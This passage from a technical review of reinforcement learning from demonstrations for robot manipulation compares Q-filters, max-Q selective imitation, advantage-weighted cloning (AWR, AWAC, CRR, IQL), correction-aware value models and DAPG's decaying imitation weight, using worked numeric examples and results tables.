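On three blocks, the full method scored 99% and cloning alone scored 1%. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the method's parts, so Nair and colleagues removed them one at a time.

The arm never stacked three blocks without hindsight replay. It also needed the cloning loss to learn to build taller towers. In the four-block task without that loss, it placed one more block and then stopped, which the researchers attribute to the risk of knocking over a block that already earns reward. The cloning loss forces the arm to continue despite this risk.

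Without the Q-filter, the actor copied every demonstration regardless of the critic. With three blocks, it learned more slowly, and the researchers conclude that the filter speeds up learning and helps the arm reach its best performance. Results on the longer tasks were mixed. The researchers suggest this is because the step reward gives a stronger signal, so learning relies less on the demonstrations and suffers less from their flaws.

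This explanation fits poorly with the other ablation. On four blocks with the step reward, the arm never succeeded without the cloning loss, so it clearly relied on the demonstrations. Two runs per method may instead be too few to show a modest benefit, or the filter may sometimes have discarded useful demonstrations. If the critic assigns a higher value to pausing than to the risky next placement, a Q-filter will discard the demonstrations that would get the arm past that point. Nair and colleagues plotted success rates and rewards but not how often the filter was open, so their results don't show which explanation is correct.

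Resets improved performance on towers of five and six blocks but hurt it on shorter towers. The researchers note that resets inflate the critic's values unrealistically. This could also affect the filter, which depends on those values, but they did not examine resets and the filter together in the ablation.

Later work has often adopted the filter without testing it separately. Luo, Kasaei and Schomaker (2021), in *Self-Imitation Learning by Planning*, kept the filter unchanged but replaced human demonstrations with paths that a planner found through states the arm had already visited. On their hardest obstacle-avoidance task, the success rate was 92%, compared with 68% for the same learner without demonstrations. They did not run a version without the filter, so the planner may account for the entire gain.

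### How often the filter is open

Bøhn, Moe and Johansen (2019), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance*, measured how often the filter let the cloning loss apply. Their demonstrators were hand-written control programs, which can supply an action for any state the learner visits. The programs ranged from one that completed every test in a pick-and-place task to one that completed 21% of tests in a sliding task.

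A well-behaved filter should accept nearly all of the perfect program's actions at first and fewer as the learner improves, and it should be more selective with the poor program's actions. The share of demonstrated actions that the original Q-filter accepted instead typically started low and settled somewhere between 30% and 50%, regardless of the task or the program's quality.

The low start is the clearest sign of wrongful overrides, because an untrained learner is very unlikely to choose better actions than a program that never fails. The later figures are harder to judge, because a program can complete every test without taking the quickest route, and by then the learner may have found actions that are just as good.

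Bøhn and colleagues give two reasons for this behaviour. One is that the arm acts so often that a single action hardly changes what follows, so the two values being compared are nearly equal. With the reward of −1 per step and the arm ten steps from success, an action that wastes a whole step lowers the true return by only about 0.8, and many inferior actions waste less. If the critic's errors are larger than 0.8, the filter's result in such cases will be more or less random.

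The other reason is that the actor trains directly on the critic's estimates, so it quickly learns actions that a partly trained critic overrates. These actions seem better than the demonstrator's, though in most cases they aren't. The demonstrated action has no such advantage because the demonstrator didn't choose it to maximise the critic's estimate.

The new filter uses a separate critic, trained on runs by the control program alone and then frozen, to estimate the value of the demonstrated action. The learner's own critic, which starts as a copy of the frozen one, estimates the value of the learner's action. Over five runs per method, the new filter accepted most of the perfect program's actions for copying, was more selective with the weaker programs, and accepted fewer actions as the learner improved. It did considerably better than the original filter at pick-and-place and reached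 the same final level in pushing and sliding. Starting the original method from the same pre-trained critic made little difference, so the gain seems to come from the better comparison rather than from starting with a trained critic.

The new comparison also has a weakness, which Bøhn and colleagues acknowledge. One critic estimates value as if the program keeps control, and the other as if the learner does. If the program is good at placing blocks and the learner isn't, every action by the program will look better, even a grasp no better than the learner's. The filter then favours copying, which is useful early in training, but it can't identify which action in a sequence led to the better result.

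### Adding a tolerance

A simpler change is to keep one critic and require a clear margin before overriding. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort*, studied robots that can ask a person to take over for an episode, at a cost. Successful human episodes became demonstrations, and the filter cloned an action whenever

Q(s,a) > Q(s,π(s)) − ε|Q(s,π(s))|

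With ε = 0, this is the original Q-filter. Suppose the estimated value of the actor's action is −20. With ε = 0.02, the paper's usual setting, the filter keeps the cloning loss until the estimate for the demonstrated action falls below −20.4. With ε = 0.1, the paper's setting for a real wheeled robot, the limit would be −22.

They compared the two versions on a simulated block-pushing task with 120 human demonstrations and five runs each. With no tolerance, the filter discarded most of the demonstrations and the arm learned more slowly. A tolerance of only 2% made a difference, so many of the comparisons must have been close, which supports the first of Bøhn and colleagues' explanations.

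The tolerance always favours the demonstrator in a near-tie, so it also holds the actor back from small real improvements, much as the large margin does. Its size is also somewhat arbitrary. Because it is a fraction of the estimated value, it is almost zero where that value is near zero. This happens close to the goal when the reward is −1 per step. If only success is rewarded, it can happen nearly everywhere early in training, when the critic is least reliable. Adding the same constant to every reward would also change which demonstrations pass the filter, even where it doesn't change which action is best.

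Rigter and colleagues suggest starting with a large ε and gradually reducing it, but they did not test this. *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts how strongly the actor copies the demonstrations according to how much several critics disagree. With either change, the actor can still maximise a mistaken critic's estimates, but it is less likely to lose the demonstrations' influence at the same time.

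### Oscillation

The filter applies either the whole cloning loss to a record or none of it, so when the critic's values for the demonstrator's and actor's actions are close, a tiny change in the critic can switch the loss on or off. The size of the resulting jump in the loss depends on how far apart the actions are, not on how much their values differ. If the demonstrator grips a block from the left and the actor grips it equally well from the right, the filter may keep switching between a strong pull towards the left grip and no pull.

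*SCAPE* reports that the Q-filter tends to produce oscillating gradients that keep the policy from converging, and attributes this to the filter's yes-or-no decisions. It credits the observation to Nair and colleagues, but their paper doesn't contain it. The evidence therefore has to come from SCAPE's own experiments, in which a robot learns how stiffly to grip fragile objects. The 25 demonstrations closed the gripper without regard for how much force the object could bear, so copying them faithfully would break things.

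In the pick-and-place test, the learner consistently broke the object during exploration when it cloned without the filter, and behaved much more safely with it. The filter is best suited to cases like this one, where the reward penalised force and the critic's value estimates could therefore reflect what was wrong with the demonstrations.

To deal with the oscillation, SCAPE adds an imitation regulator. Once the learner succeeds in 65% of attempts at this task, it clones its own stored experience instead of the demonstrations. This gave a higher average success rate and less variation than the filter alone. The filter remains in place after the change and still makes yes-or-no decisions, which suggests that abrupt switching wasn't the whole problem. Continued exposure to bad demonstrations is probably part of the cause, as SCAPE itself mentions.

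The Q-filter did worse than a fading weight in *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations*. The paper also lists the lack of a smooth transition as a possible reason, but doesn't separate its effect from that of the critic's early mistakes.

Another option is to turn the cloning loss on and off without using the critic. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Sigmoid-Bounded Entropy for Real-World Robot Learning* (2026) applies the loss only where the actor's average action is more than a set distance from the expert's. The actor is free to adjust within that distance. A bad value estimate can't turn the loss off, and the paper says that this method reduces drift when the critic's estimates fluctuate. But the loss stays on where the learner has found a very different and better action, which is where the Q-filter would ideally turn it off.

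### Max-Q Selective Imitation

Recent robot systems often learn from interventions, in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it gets into trouble. These interventions are worth filtering. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks and scored about 40,000 steps of intervention with a separately trained critic. The interventions were further from the best action than ordinary demonstrations. People also often corrected the robot towards a different solution from the one it eventually learned, such as gripping from the other side. The critic's scores are themselves learned value estimates, but the finding makes sense because a person who takes over halfway has to start from wherever the robot got stuck.

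Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, propose a filter for this setting. For each sampled state, the critic scores the actor's own action and the stored one, which may come from a person or from the robot. The actor then trains to reproduce the winner:

a* = whichever of π(s) and the stored action has the higher Q

L = ‖π(s) − a*‖²

This method resembles the Q-filter but lacks the term that pushes the actor towards actions the critic rates higher. In the earlier example of the gripper above the block, the actor's action is 1 cm and the stored action is 4 cm. If the critic rates the stored action higher, the actor moves towards 4 cm, as before. If it rates the actor's own action higher, that action becomes the target. For an actor that outputs a single action, the error is then zero and the actor doesn't change, whereas under the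 original method it would have moved on to 0.9 cm. A mistaken critic can still make this learner ignore a good demonstration, but it can't push the learner towards an action that nobody has tried.

Improvement has to come from trial and error instead. The robot adds some noise to its actions, and if a variation turns out well, it enters the buffer, where the critic can later rate it above the actor's current choice. But the critic may also overrate a bad stored action, including one of the robot's own, and the actor will then copy it.

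The critic also differs, in that it scores a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, instead of a single action. Two chunks can lead to noticeably different outcomes where two single actions hardly would, so scoring chunks may also reduce the near-ties that cause problems for the original filter. The critic is trained on Monte Carlo returns instead of bootstrapped targets, and Wang and Wang argue that this gives successful interventions full credit immediately.

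It may also credit a poor action for a success that came from someone else. If the robot makes a poor move and a person then takes over and completes the task, the return recorded for that move includes the person's success, so the critic may assign the move a high value. *Max-Q Selective Imitation* does not measure this effect. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced the HIL-SERL system, describes a similar problem with a bootstrapped critic. It advises against repeated long interventions that end in success, because they cause the critic to overestimate values early in training.

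Wang and Wang use a hard switch, rejecting both blended targets and a minimum gap between the scores. They argue that a blended target would keep pulling the actor towards old actions even after it had surpassed them. The actor would then keep training towards behaviour that differs from what it does in practice, leaving it less prepared for the situations it meets. With a hard switch, that pull ends once the actor's own action scores higher.

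This objection is sound against a fixed blend but weaker against a soft weight that falls to zero as the demonstration's advantage disappears. It also depends on the critic correctly identifying the better action. Wang and Wang accept that noisy early estimates can select poor targets, and they average several critics' scores to reduce the noise. Oscillation should be a smaller problem here than with the original filter, because when the critic's ranking flips, the pull toward the demonstration stops and is not replaced by a push from the critic.

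The main real-world test was to pick up a USB plug and insert it into a port on a motherboard, starting from 20 demonstrations. The fastest version of the method used a chunked actor based on ACT.

| Method | Time to best result | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Max-Q with ACT actor | 0.5 hours | 99% |
| Max-Q with flow-based actor | 0.8 hours | 96% |
| Simpler version without the chunked actor | 1.0 hours | 96% |
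| HIL-SERL | 5.0 hours | 100% |

The result was similar in two simulated tasks. In peg insertion, the ACT version reached 99% after 0.32 hours and HIL-SERL reached 100% after 3.19 hours. But for every method except HIL-SERL, timing in the simulations began at the first saved checkpoint and so left out some early training. The gap in training steps, about 4,400 against 100,000, is too large to be explained by this omission.

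The HIL-SERL paper reports 100% success on a similar USB task after 2.5 hours, half the five-hour baseline, though on a different set-up. Compared with that result, the new method would be five times as fast instead of ten.

It is unknown how much of the speed comes from the selection rule, because the method changes the critic's targets, the actor's loss and the length of the action sequence all at once. The simpler version's result suggests that chunking accounts for part of the gain, but no experiment pairs the selection rule with a bootstrapped critic, or the Monte Carlo critic with an actor that copies every action. Wang and Wang plan to report these comparisons. They also plan to count how often the rule selects the actor's own action as training goes on, with separate counts for when the alternative is a human intervention and when it is one of the robot's earlier actions.

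## Weighting demonstrated actions by estimated advantage

A Q-filter gives a demonstrated action either full weight or none, so an action that the critic rates just below the actor's own counts for as little as a disastrous one. Advantage weighting instead multiplies the cloning loss on each recorded action by a weight that rises smoothly with the action's estimated advantage A. The usual weight is

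w = exp(A/β)

An action with an advantage of zero gets a weight of 1. Better actions get larger weights, and worse actions get smaller ones that never reach zero. The temperature β sets how sharply the weight changes with the advantage. At a very high temperature, all the weights are close to 1, so the method is effectively ordinary behaviour cloning.

### Where the exponential comes from

Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, derive this weight by maximizing a policy's improvement over its data while keeping the policy close to the data. In a given state, the data contain action a with frequency μ(a), and the new policy chooses it with probability π(a). The improvement is the new policy's average advantage over the data, Σ π(a)A(a).

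With no limit, the answer would be to put all the probability on the action with the highest estimated advantage. But the advantages describe the states that the data visit, and a very different policy would soon reach others. The derivation therefore limits the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the data:

KL = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/μ(a))

This is zero when the policy matches the data, and infinite if the policy uses an action that the data never contain. Peng and colleagues turn the limit into a price of β per unit of divergence, so the quantity to maximise becomes

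Σ π(a)A(a) − β Σ π(a) log(π(a)/μ(a))

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another must gain nothing. Adding probability to action a changes the total at the rate A(a) − β log(π(a)/μ(a)) − β, so this rate must be the same for every action. It follows that log(π(a)/μ(a)) equals A(a)/β plus a constant, and therefore

π*(a) = μ(a) exp(A(a)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the data contain two grips equally often, with advantages of 1 and −1, and β is 1. The exponential factors are 2.72 and 0.37, so the improved policy uses the better grip 88% of the time. Its average advantage is 0.76 and its divergence costs 0.33, which leaves 0.43. Always using the better grip would leave only 0.31, and copying the data would leave 0.

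The last step is to fit a neural network to π*. Nobody needs to know μ for this, because the recorded actions already occur with frequency μ(a). Weighting each one by exp(A/β) is enough:

L = −Σ exp(Aᵢ/β) log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

If the policy is a bell curve of fixed width centered on one action, −log π is a scaled squared distance from that action plus a constant, so this loss is the earlier cloning loss multiplied by a weight.

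Strictly, each weight should also be divided by Z, which differs between states. Most methods omit this division, and some evidence supports that choice. In *AWAC*, Nair, Gupta and colleagues (2020) estimated Z from ten sampled actions per state, and success on a simulated door-opening task fell from 95% to 0%. They suggest that errors in the estimates of Z outweighed the benefit of the correction.

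### Four estimates of the advantage

The derivation assumes that the advantages are known. In practice, each method has to estimate them, and methods differ in both the value they assign to the recorded action and the baseline they subtract from that value.

| Method | Value of the recorded action | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) | Return that followed in the recording | Average return of the data from that state |
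| Advantage weighted actor critic (AWAC) | Critic's estimate for the current policy | Critic's average over the policy's own actions |
| Critic regularized regression (CRR) | Critic's estimate for the current policy | Average, or highest, over several actions sampled from the policy |
| Implicit Q-learning (IQL) | Lower of two critics' estimates | High estimate of the value of the recorded actions |

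AWR compares a recorded action with the rest of the data, not with what the learner would have done. Peng and colleagues usually mix some bootstrapping into the return to reduce noise, but plain Monte Carlo returns also work, though somewhat less well. On fixed datasets of a million steps from trained programs, AWR matched or beat the programs that supplied the data.

However, weighting actions by their observed returns can favour lucky actions over better ones. *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov et al., 2020) gives the example of two slot-machine arms. The first pays 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the second always pays 0.9. Two thirds of the recorded pulls are of the first arm. The average return is 0.63, so a lucky pull of the first arm has an advantage of 0.37 and a pull of the second has an advantage of 0.27. Lucky pulls are as common as pulls of the second arm, so AWR's exponential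 weights favour the worse arm at every temperature. A critic that had learned each arm's average payoff would give advantages of −0.13 for the first arm and 0.27 for the second, and the weights would then favour the second arm at any temperature below about 0.58.

An action's return also reflects the demonstrator's later mistakes. If a demonstrator grasps a block well and then drops it, the low return reduces the weight on the good grasp.

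AWAC and CRR avoid both problems by using a bootstrapped critic. Like the Q-filter, they compare the demonstrated action with the learner's own behaviour. *How to Spend Your Robot Time* (2022) notes that CRR with exponential weights is equivalent to AWAC when the data are fixed. In tests by Nair, Gupta and colleagues on a simulated running robot, AWAC learned about ten times faster than methods based on returns. But AWAC's targets need the critic's estimate for the policy's action in the next state, and the data may contain no similar action.

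*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced IQL, which trains its critic without estimating the value of any action missing from the data. A second network, V, learns a value for each state from the recorded actions alone. Its loss weights the squared error by τ where a recorded action's value is above V and by 1 − τ where it is below. Suppose a state has two equally common recorded actions worth −20 and −10. V settles at their mean, −15, when τ = 0.5, and at −11, close to the better action's value, when τ = 0.9. The critic's target is then r + γV(s′).

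This V estimates the return if the learner continues from the next state with roughly the best recorded action. A good grasp therefore keeps its high value even if the demonstrator dropped the block, as long as another recording continues well from a similar state. The target averages over chance outcomes before V picks out the better actions, so lucky outcomes don't inflate it the way they inflate a single return.

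The choice of advantage estimate can matter more than the form of the weight. AWAC and IQL both use exponential weights but estimate advantage differently. Kostrikov and colleagues tested them on six tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. The data for the larger mazes contained few or no good complete routes to copy. IQL's scores totaled 378, compared with 108 for AWAC and 100 for plain cloning. *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) still uses IQL's estimate, defining advantage as the lower of two critics' values minus V.

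The gain over plain cloning is much smaller when the recorded actions differ little in quality. With human demonstrations of a simulated hand spinning a pen, IQL scored 71.5 and plain cloning scored 63.9. With human demonstrations of opening a door and hammering a nail, both methods scored below 5.

### One batch under hard and soft weights

Suppose a batch contains four demonstrated actions with estimated advantages of 2, 0.5, −0.1 and −2. The table gives each action's weight, with its share of the batch's total weight in brackets.

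| Advantage | Hard filter | Exponential, β = 1 | Exponential, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 (50%) | 7.39 (73%) | 2,981 (99.7%) |
| 0.5 | 1 (50%) | 1.65 (16%) | 7.39 (0.2%) |
| −0.1 | 0 (0%) | 0.90 (9%) | 0.67 (0.02%) |
| −2 | 0 (0%) | 0.14 (1%) | 0.0003 (0%) |

The hard filter gives the first two actions equal weight and the last two no weight. At β = 1, the exponential rule keeps the near-tie, with an advantage of −0.1, but gives almost no weight to the action at −2. At β = 0.25, the learner effectively copies only one action.

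If the critic is wrong by 0.5, the effect depends on where the error occurs. The next table shows how much of the total weight moves from one action to another.

| Error of +0.5 on | Hard filter | β = 1 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action at −0.1 | 33% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The action at 2 | 0% | 9% | 0.2% |
| All four actions | 33% | 0% | 0% |

The hard filter changes more than the exponential rule when an error moves an action's estimated advantage across zero, as in the first and third rows, and doesn't change otherwise. The exponential rule responds to every error on a single action, but only by a limited factor, e^0.5 = 1.65 at β = 1. An equal error on all four actions multiplies every exponential weight by the same factor and leaves the shares unchanged. Bøhn and colleagues found for the Q-filter that many demonstrated actions are nearly as good as the learner's own, so small errors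 around zero are common, and soft weights protect against them.

Soft weights give no protection against large errors. Suppose the critic rates the best action at −2 instead of 2. The hard filter drops it entirely. With soft weights, its share falls from 73% to 5% at β = 1 and to almost zero at β = 0.25. The opposite mistake is worse under soft weights than under the hard filter. If the critic rates the worst action at 2, that action receives 33% of the weight under the hard filter, 43% at β = 1 and 50% at β = 0.25. The exponential weight depends only on the size of the estimate, not its reliability, so reducing this harm requires a separate measure of the critic's uncertainty.

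### Temperature and clipping

The low temperature looks stable in the error table only because one action already has nearly all the weight. At β = 0.25, an error of 0.5 multiplies an action's weight by 7.4, so if the highest-weighted action is overrated, the learner copies little else. Most implementations therefore cap the weights, at 20 in AWR and CRR and at 100 in IQL. With a cap of 20, the shares at β = 0.25 become 71%, 26%, 2% and 0%. The cap limits how much an overrated action can dominate, but it can't restore a good action whose weight has fallen to nearly zero.

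Peng and colleagues used β = 0.05 in all their experiments. That temperature and their cap of 20 would give the first two actions in this batch almost exactly half the weight each and the others almost none. This is nearly the same result as the hard filter's, and an error of 0.5 on the third action would raise its weight to a third of the total. With a low temperature and a cap, the weights change gradually only in a narrow band around zero, here from about −0.15 to 0.15.

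The right width for that band depends on the scale of the rewards, as does the large margin in deep Q-learning. AWAC used a temperature of 0.3 for manipulation and 1.0 for simpler movement tasks. Kostrikov and colleagues multiply the advantage by their constant, so their settings of 0.5, 3 and 10 correspond to temperatures of 2, 0.33 and 0.1. They used the temperature of 2, which keeps the weights closest to plain cloning, for the human demonstrations. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that leaving out reward normalisation cut IQL's total score by 17%. A rule that exponentiates differences in reward should be sensitive to their scale, although other implementation choices lowered the score almost as much.

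### Binary and exponential weights in CRR

Wang and colleagues tested both kinds of weight inside the same method. Their binary rule copies an action if its advantage is positive, and a stricter version copies it only if it is rated higher than every one of several actions sampled from the policy. The data came from programs at various stages of training and included many failures, and the learner could not collect more. The table shows eight of the sixteen movement tasks, with the highest score for each in bold. D4PG, in the last column, is a standard actor-critic method that does no cloning.

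| Task | Plain cloning | Exponential | Binary | Strict binary | D4PG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 386 | 664 | **860** | 858 | 855 |
| Walker, stand | 386 | 797 | 881 | **929** | **929** |
| Cheetah, run | 407 | **577** | 453 | 415 | 308 |
| Humanoid, run | 382 | **586** | 412 | 226 | 1 |
| Humanoid, corridor | 220 | **918** | 484 | 245 | 4 |
| Humanoid, gaps | 149 | **546** | 149 | 33 | 5 |
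| Rodent, gaps | 463 | **957** | 492 | 392 | 176 |
| Rodent, two-tap | 325 | 543 | **615** | 588 | 16 |

Across the sixteen tasks, the binary rule beat the exponential one on nine and lost on seven, but its losses were much larger than its wins. Its biggest lead was 196 points, on cartpole, while the exponential rule led by about 400 or more on three of the obstacle and corridor tasks. The two rules performed about equally well on four tasks with a simulated robot arm.

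Wang and colleagues suggest that on easy tasks a few good actions are enough to learn from, so the exponential rule does worse because it keeps copying mediocre ones, while on hard tasks the learner needs far more examples. On humanoid running, the binary rule kept only 10% to 12% of the recorded actions, and its strict version kept 2% to 5%. The strict version scored well below plain cloning, which copies every action. These percentages fit the explanation, but nobody checked how many of the rejected actions were good.

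Wang and colleagues also describe an error in the opposite direction. As training goes on, overestimation tends to raise the estimated value of poor recorded actions relative to the policy's, so the learner copies more of them when it should need them less. This would harm both rules.

For all the CRR scores, the program chose each action by sampling several from the policy and picking one with a probability that rises with the critic's estimate. This extra step generally improved the results, so the table doesn't measure the effect of the training weights alone.

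### Reweighting the data or climbing the critic

Binary CRR applies nearly the same test as the Q-filter but belongs to a different design. In CRR, AWR, AWAC and the usual form of IQL, the critic supplies only a number, the weight on a recorded action. The actor never moves in the direction that raises the critic's estimate. In the Q-filter method it does, with cloning as a counterweight. TD3+BC, a widely used method for fixed datasets, has the same structure as the Q-filter method but without the filter. It maximises

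αQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

In the earlier example of the gripper above the block, the recordings might show it moving down by 1 cm or by 4 cm. A reweighting method will choose a distance between these, however wrong the critic is. A method that adjusts the action to increase the critic's estimate can choose 0.5 cm or 5 cm if the estimate rises in that direction. That action may be better, or the critic may overrate it because the data contain no evidence about it.

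The same critic can be used in either design. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) describes obtaining a policy from IQL's values either by advantage-weighted cloning or by maximizing the critic's estimates with an added cloning term. So readers can't always tell from a method's name whether its policy can choose actions outside the data.

The D4PG column shows how much the difference can matter. D4PG uses the same kind of critic as CRR, but its actor maximizes the critic's estimates with no term keeping it near the data. It matched the best CRR scores on cartpole and standing, where the data probably cover most of what the body can do, but scored almost nothing on every humanoid task. The comparison is imperfect because Wang and colleagues gave D4PG a different network that suited it better. It also only shows the danger of maximizing the critic's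 estimates with no cloning term at all. When there is a cloning term, the outcome depends on its strength. In *SelfBC*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) weakened the cloning term in TD3+BC step by step. Scores first rose as the policy moved away from mediocre data, then fell as it moved too far.

A reweighted policy can still produce an action that nobody recorded, so describing it as "near the data" can mislead. Liu and colleagues prove that for an actor with a single output, weighted cloning amounts to copying the weighted average of the recorded actions. If half the demonstrations show a block gripped from the left and half from the right, with equal weights, the average is a grip through the middle. CRR's policy can represent up to five separate groups of actions, which reduces this problem.

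A reweighting method can do much better than its demonstrators if it also trains on its own attempts. AWAC adds these attempts to the buffer, where a better action found by chance can receive a high weight. For each of three tasks with a simulated five-fingered hand, Nair, Gupta and colleagues started with 25 human demonstrations and 500 attempts by a policy cloned from them. Cloning the demonstrations succeeded in 73% of attempts at spinning a pen, 10% at opening a door and 2% at moving a ball. After training on its own attempts as well, AWAC reached 98%, 95% and 54%.

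They also compared AWAC on three real robots with a learner that maximizes the critic's value estimates and adds a cloning loss, like the Q-filter method without its filter. AWAC improved steadily, while the other learner made slow progress or none. The two performed equally well on an easier simulated running task, so reweighting seems to help in tasks where a poorly trained critic can ruin the starting policy.

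### Stale actions and noisy switches

Wang and Wang object that blended targets keep pulling the actor towards actions it has surpassed. This objection also applies to exponential weights, because exponential weights never reach zero.

A low weight on a recorded action changes the policy only when a better recorded action in the same or a similar state competes with that action. If a state has only one recorded action, with a weight of 0.01, nothing else in the loss concerns that state, so the actor still minimizes the loss there by copying the action exactly. A hard filter that sets the weight to zero removes the pull toward that action, but without a term that trains the actor to maximize the critic's value estimate, the actor's behaviour in that state depends on whatever the network has learned from other states.

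Peng and colleagues' tests with different buffer sizes show this staleness. A larger buffer keeps old actions for longer, so the policy, which must stay close to the buffer's contents, changes more slowly. A small buffer, however, could make training unstable. The pull towards old actions is therefore partly useful, because it also slows the damage from a bad critic.

The objections to hard switches are that they turn small errors into large changes, as in the batch above, and can discard most of the data. CRR's results give some support to each side. The hard rule did better where a few good actions were enough to learn the task, and the soft rule did better where the learner needed many examples, including the near-ties. Which rule suits a set of human demonstrations depends on how much of the set is bad, and an untrained critic's estimates are not a reliable measure of that.

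Liu and colleagues propose replacing the demonstrated actions instead of changing their weights. Their learner starts from a policy trained on the data, and the cloning term then pulls it towards a slowly moving average of its own earlier policies, so it can gradually move away from poor demonstrations. The method scored best among comparable methods on a standard set of simulated movement tasks, particularly with data from non-experts. But after enough updates the cloning term no longer pulls the policy towards the demonstrations, so a persistent error in the critic could lead the learner away from a good demonstrator just as gradually.

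### Mistakes and corrections in human demonstrations

Advantage weights depend on accurate value estimates, and many recent robot systems train those estimates to predict how far through a recording each state occurs. A state halfway through a successful demonstration gets a target of 0.5, and the final state gets 1. Qin, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Monotonic Progress*, point out that people often fumble a grasp, notice and try again. Because the targets rise steadily, the fumble counts as progress too, and a learner that weights actions by progress will copy it.

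The ReTVL method has annotators add one label, marking the moment when a person starts to correct a mistake. Training then compares pairs of states around that moment so that the value is higher shortly before the mistake than at the mark, and rises again as the correction takes effect. Elsewhere, training still uses the usual progress targets.

The system then weights short sequences of actions by how much the value rises over them. The weight is linear in this gain instead of exponential, and is clipped between 0 and 1. A sequence with an average gain gets 0.5, and one whose gain is two standard deviations below average gets 0. Because the system compares each sequence with the rest of the dataset and not with the learner's own action, the weights determine which parts of a demonstration to copy but don't measure whether the learner's own action would be better.

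Qin and colleagues first tested the values on 20 held-out recordings for each of four tasks with a real robot arm. ReTVL gave the state before a mistake a higher value than the state at the correction in 74% of comparisons, while none of three progress-based models exceeded 33%. Robometer, the model whose values followed the order of events most closely in clean recordings, scored only 9%. A value model can therefore track overall progress almost perfectly and still miss nearly every mistake.

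They then trained policies on separate recordings of mixed quality, 80 for the spoon task and 200 for each other task, and ran each policy 20 times per task.

| Task | Plain cloning | Progress-based weights | ReTVL weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a spoon | 60% | 65% | 85% |
| Stack three blocks | 45% | 80% | 95% |
| Fold a towel | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Open a drawer | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| Average | 41% | 63% | 80% |

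The weights on actions that annotators had marked as bad suggest why. Plain cloning gave them 1.0, the progress-based model 0.54 and ReTVL 0.11. The formula gives an average sequence about 0.54, so the progress-based model barely distinguished mistakes from ordinary movements. It still beat plain cloning by a wide margin, perhaps because it could identify failed recordings and long stretches without progress.

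ReTVL used the marks on the corrections, which the methods it was compared with did not have, so part of its lead may come from the extra labels. How the model uses the labels also matters, because the 74% fell to 49% when Qin and colleagues used the same marks to lower the progress targets around each mistake, without comparing pairs. They did not train a policy on the resulting values.

With 20 attempts per task, one success changes the success rate by five percentage points, so the average is more reliable than any single row. The method assumes that every correction works. If a person's second attempt also fails, the model learns from the training pairs that things were improving when they weren't, and the learner will give the failed correction a high weight.

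## Imitation losses that shrink over training

Advantage weights and the Q-filter both need a value estimate to decide which demonstrated actions to copy. A simpler approach is to copy heavily at the start of training and then reduce the weight on all imitation, assuming the learner will catch up with the demonstrator. If the weight depends only on how long training has run, a bad value estimate can't end imitation early, but imitation also won't end early when there is good evidence that the learner has overtaken the demonstrator.

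### Demonstration-augmented policy gradient

*Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017) introduced the demonstration-augmented policy gradient (DAPG) for a simulated hand with 24 joints. Training begins by cloning 25 successful demonstrations of a task, but the cloned policies usually failed. In the hammering task, the hand could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it close to the nail. The demonstrations show how to hit the nail, but this is of little use until the hand can hold the hammer properly, so the method keeps imitating them during reinforcement learning.

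In a policy gradient method, the learner tries out its current policy, and each update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. DAPG adds the demonstrations as a second sum:

g = Σ ∇log π(a|s) A(s,a) + Σ ∇log π(a|s) w

The first sum runs over the learner's own latest actions and the second over the demonstrated ones. The weight on the demonstrations is

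w = λ₀ λ₁ᵏ max A

where k is the number of iterations so far, max A is the largest advantage among the learner's own latest actions, λ₀ is 0.1 and λ₁ is 0.95.

| Iteration | Weight, as a multiple of max A | Share of the initial multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.060 | 60% |
| 50 | 0.0077 | 7.7% |
| 100 | 0.00059 | 0.6% |

The natural choice for w would be the advantage of each demonstrated action, but computing it would take extra runs or further assumptions. The method instead uses the largest advantage, which gives every demonstrated action the same weight, good or bad. It also rescales each update to change the policy by a fixed amount, so only the ratio between the two sums matters. If all the learner's advantages double, both sums double and the ratio stays the same. The advantage therefore only sets the scale, and the iteration number makes the imitation fade. After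 50 iterations, the multiple is down to 7.7% of its initial value, whether or not the learner has surpassed the demonstrator.

The next table shows how many iterations each method needed to reach 90% success, and the equivalent practice time on a real robot. Each iteration is 200 two-second attempts.

| Task | DAPG, sparse reward | Reinforcement learning alone, shaped reward | Reinforcement learning alone, sparse reward |
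|---|---|---|---|
| Move a ball to a target | 52 (5.8 hours) | 880 (98 hours) | Never |
| Hammer in a nail | 55 (6.1 hours) | 448 (50 hours) | Never |
| Open a door | 42 (4.7 hours) | 146 (16 hours) | Never |
| Turn a pen in the hand | 30 (3.3 hours) | 864 (96 hours) | 2,900 (322 hours) |

People recorded the demonstrations in virtual reality, except for the pen task, which is hard to do without a sense of touch. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on a shaped reward generated the pen demonstrations. The hands trained with DAPG moved more naturally than those trained on shaped rewards, and performed better when Rajeswaran and colleagues changed the object's mass and size.

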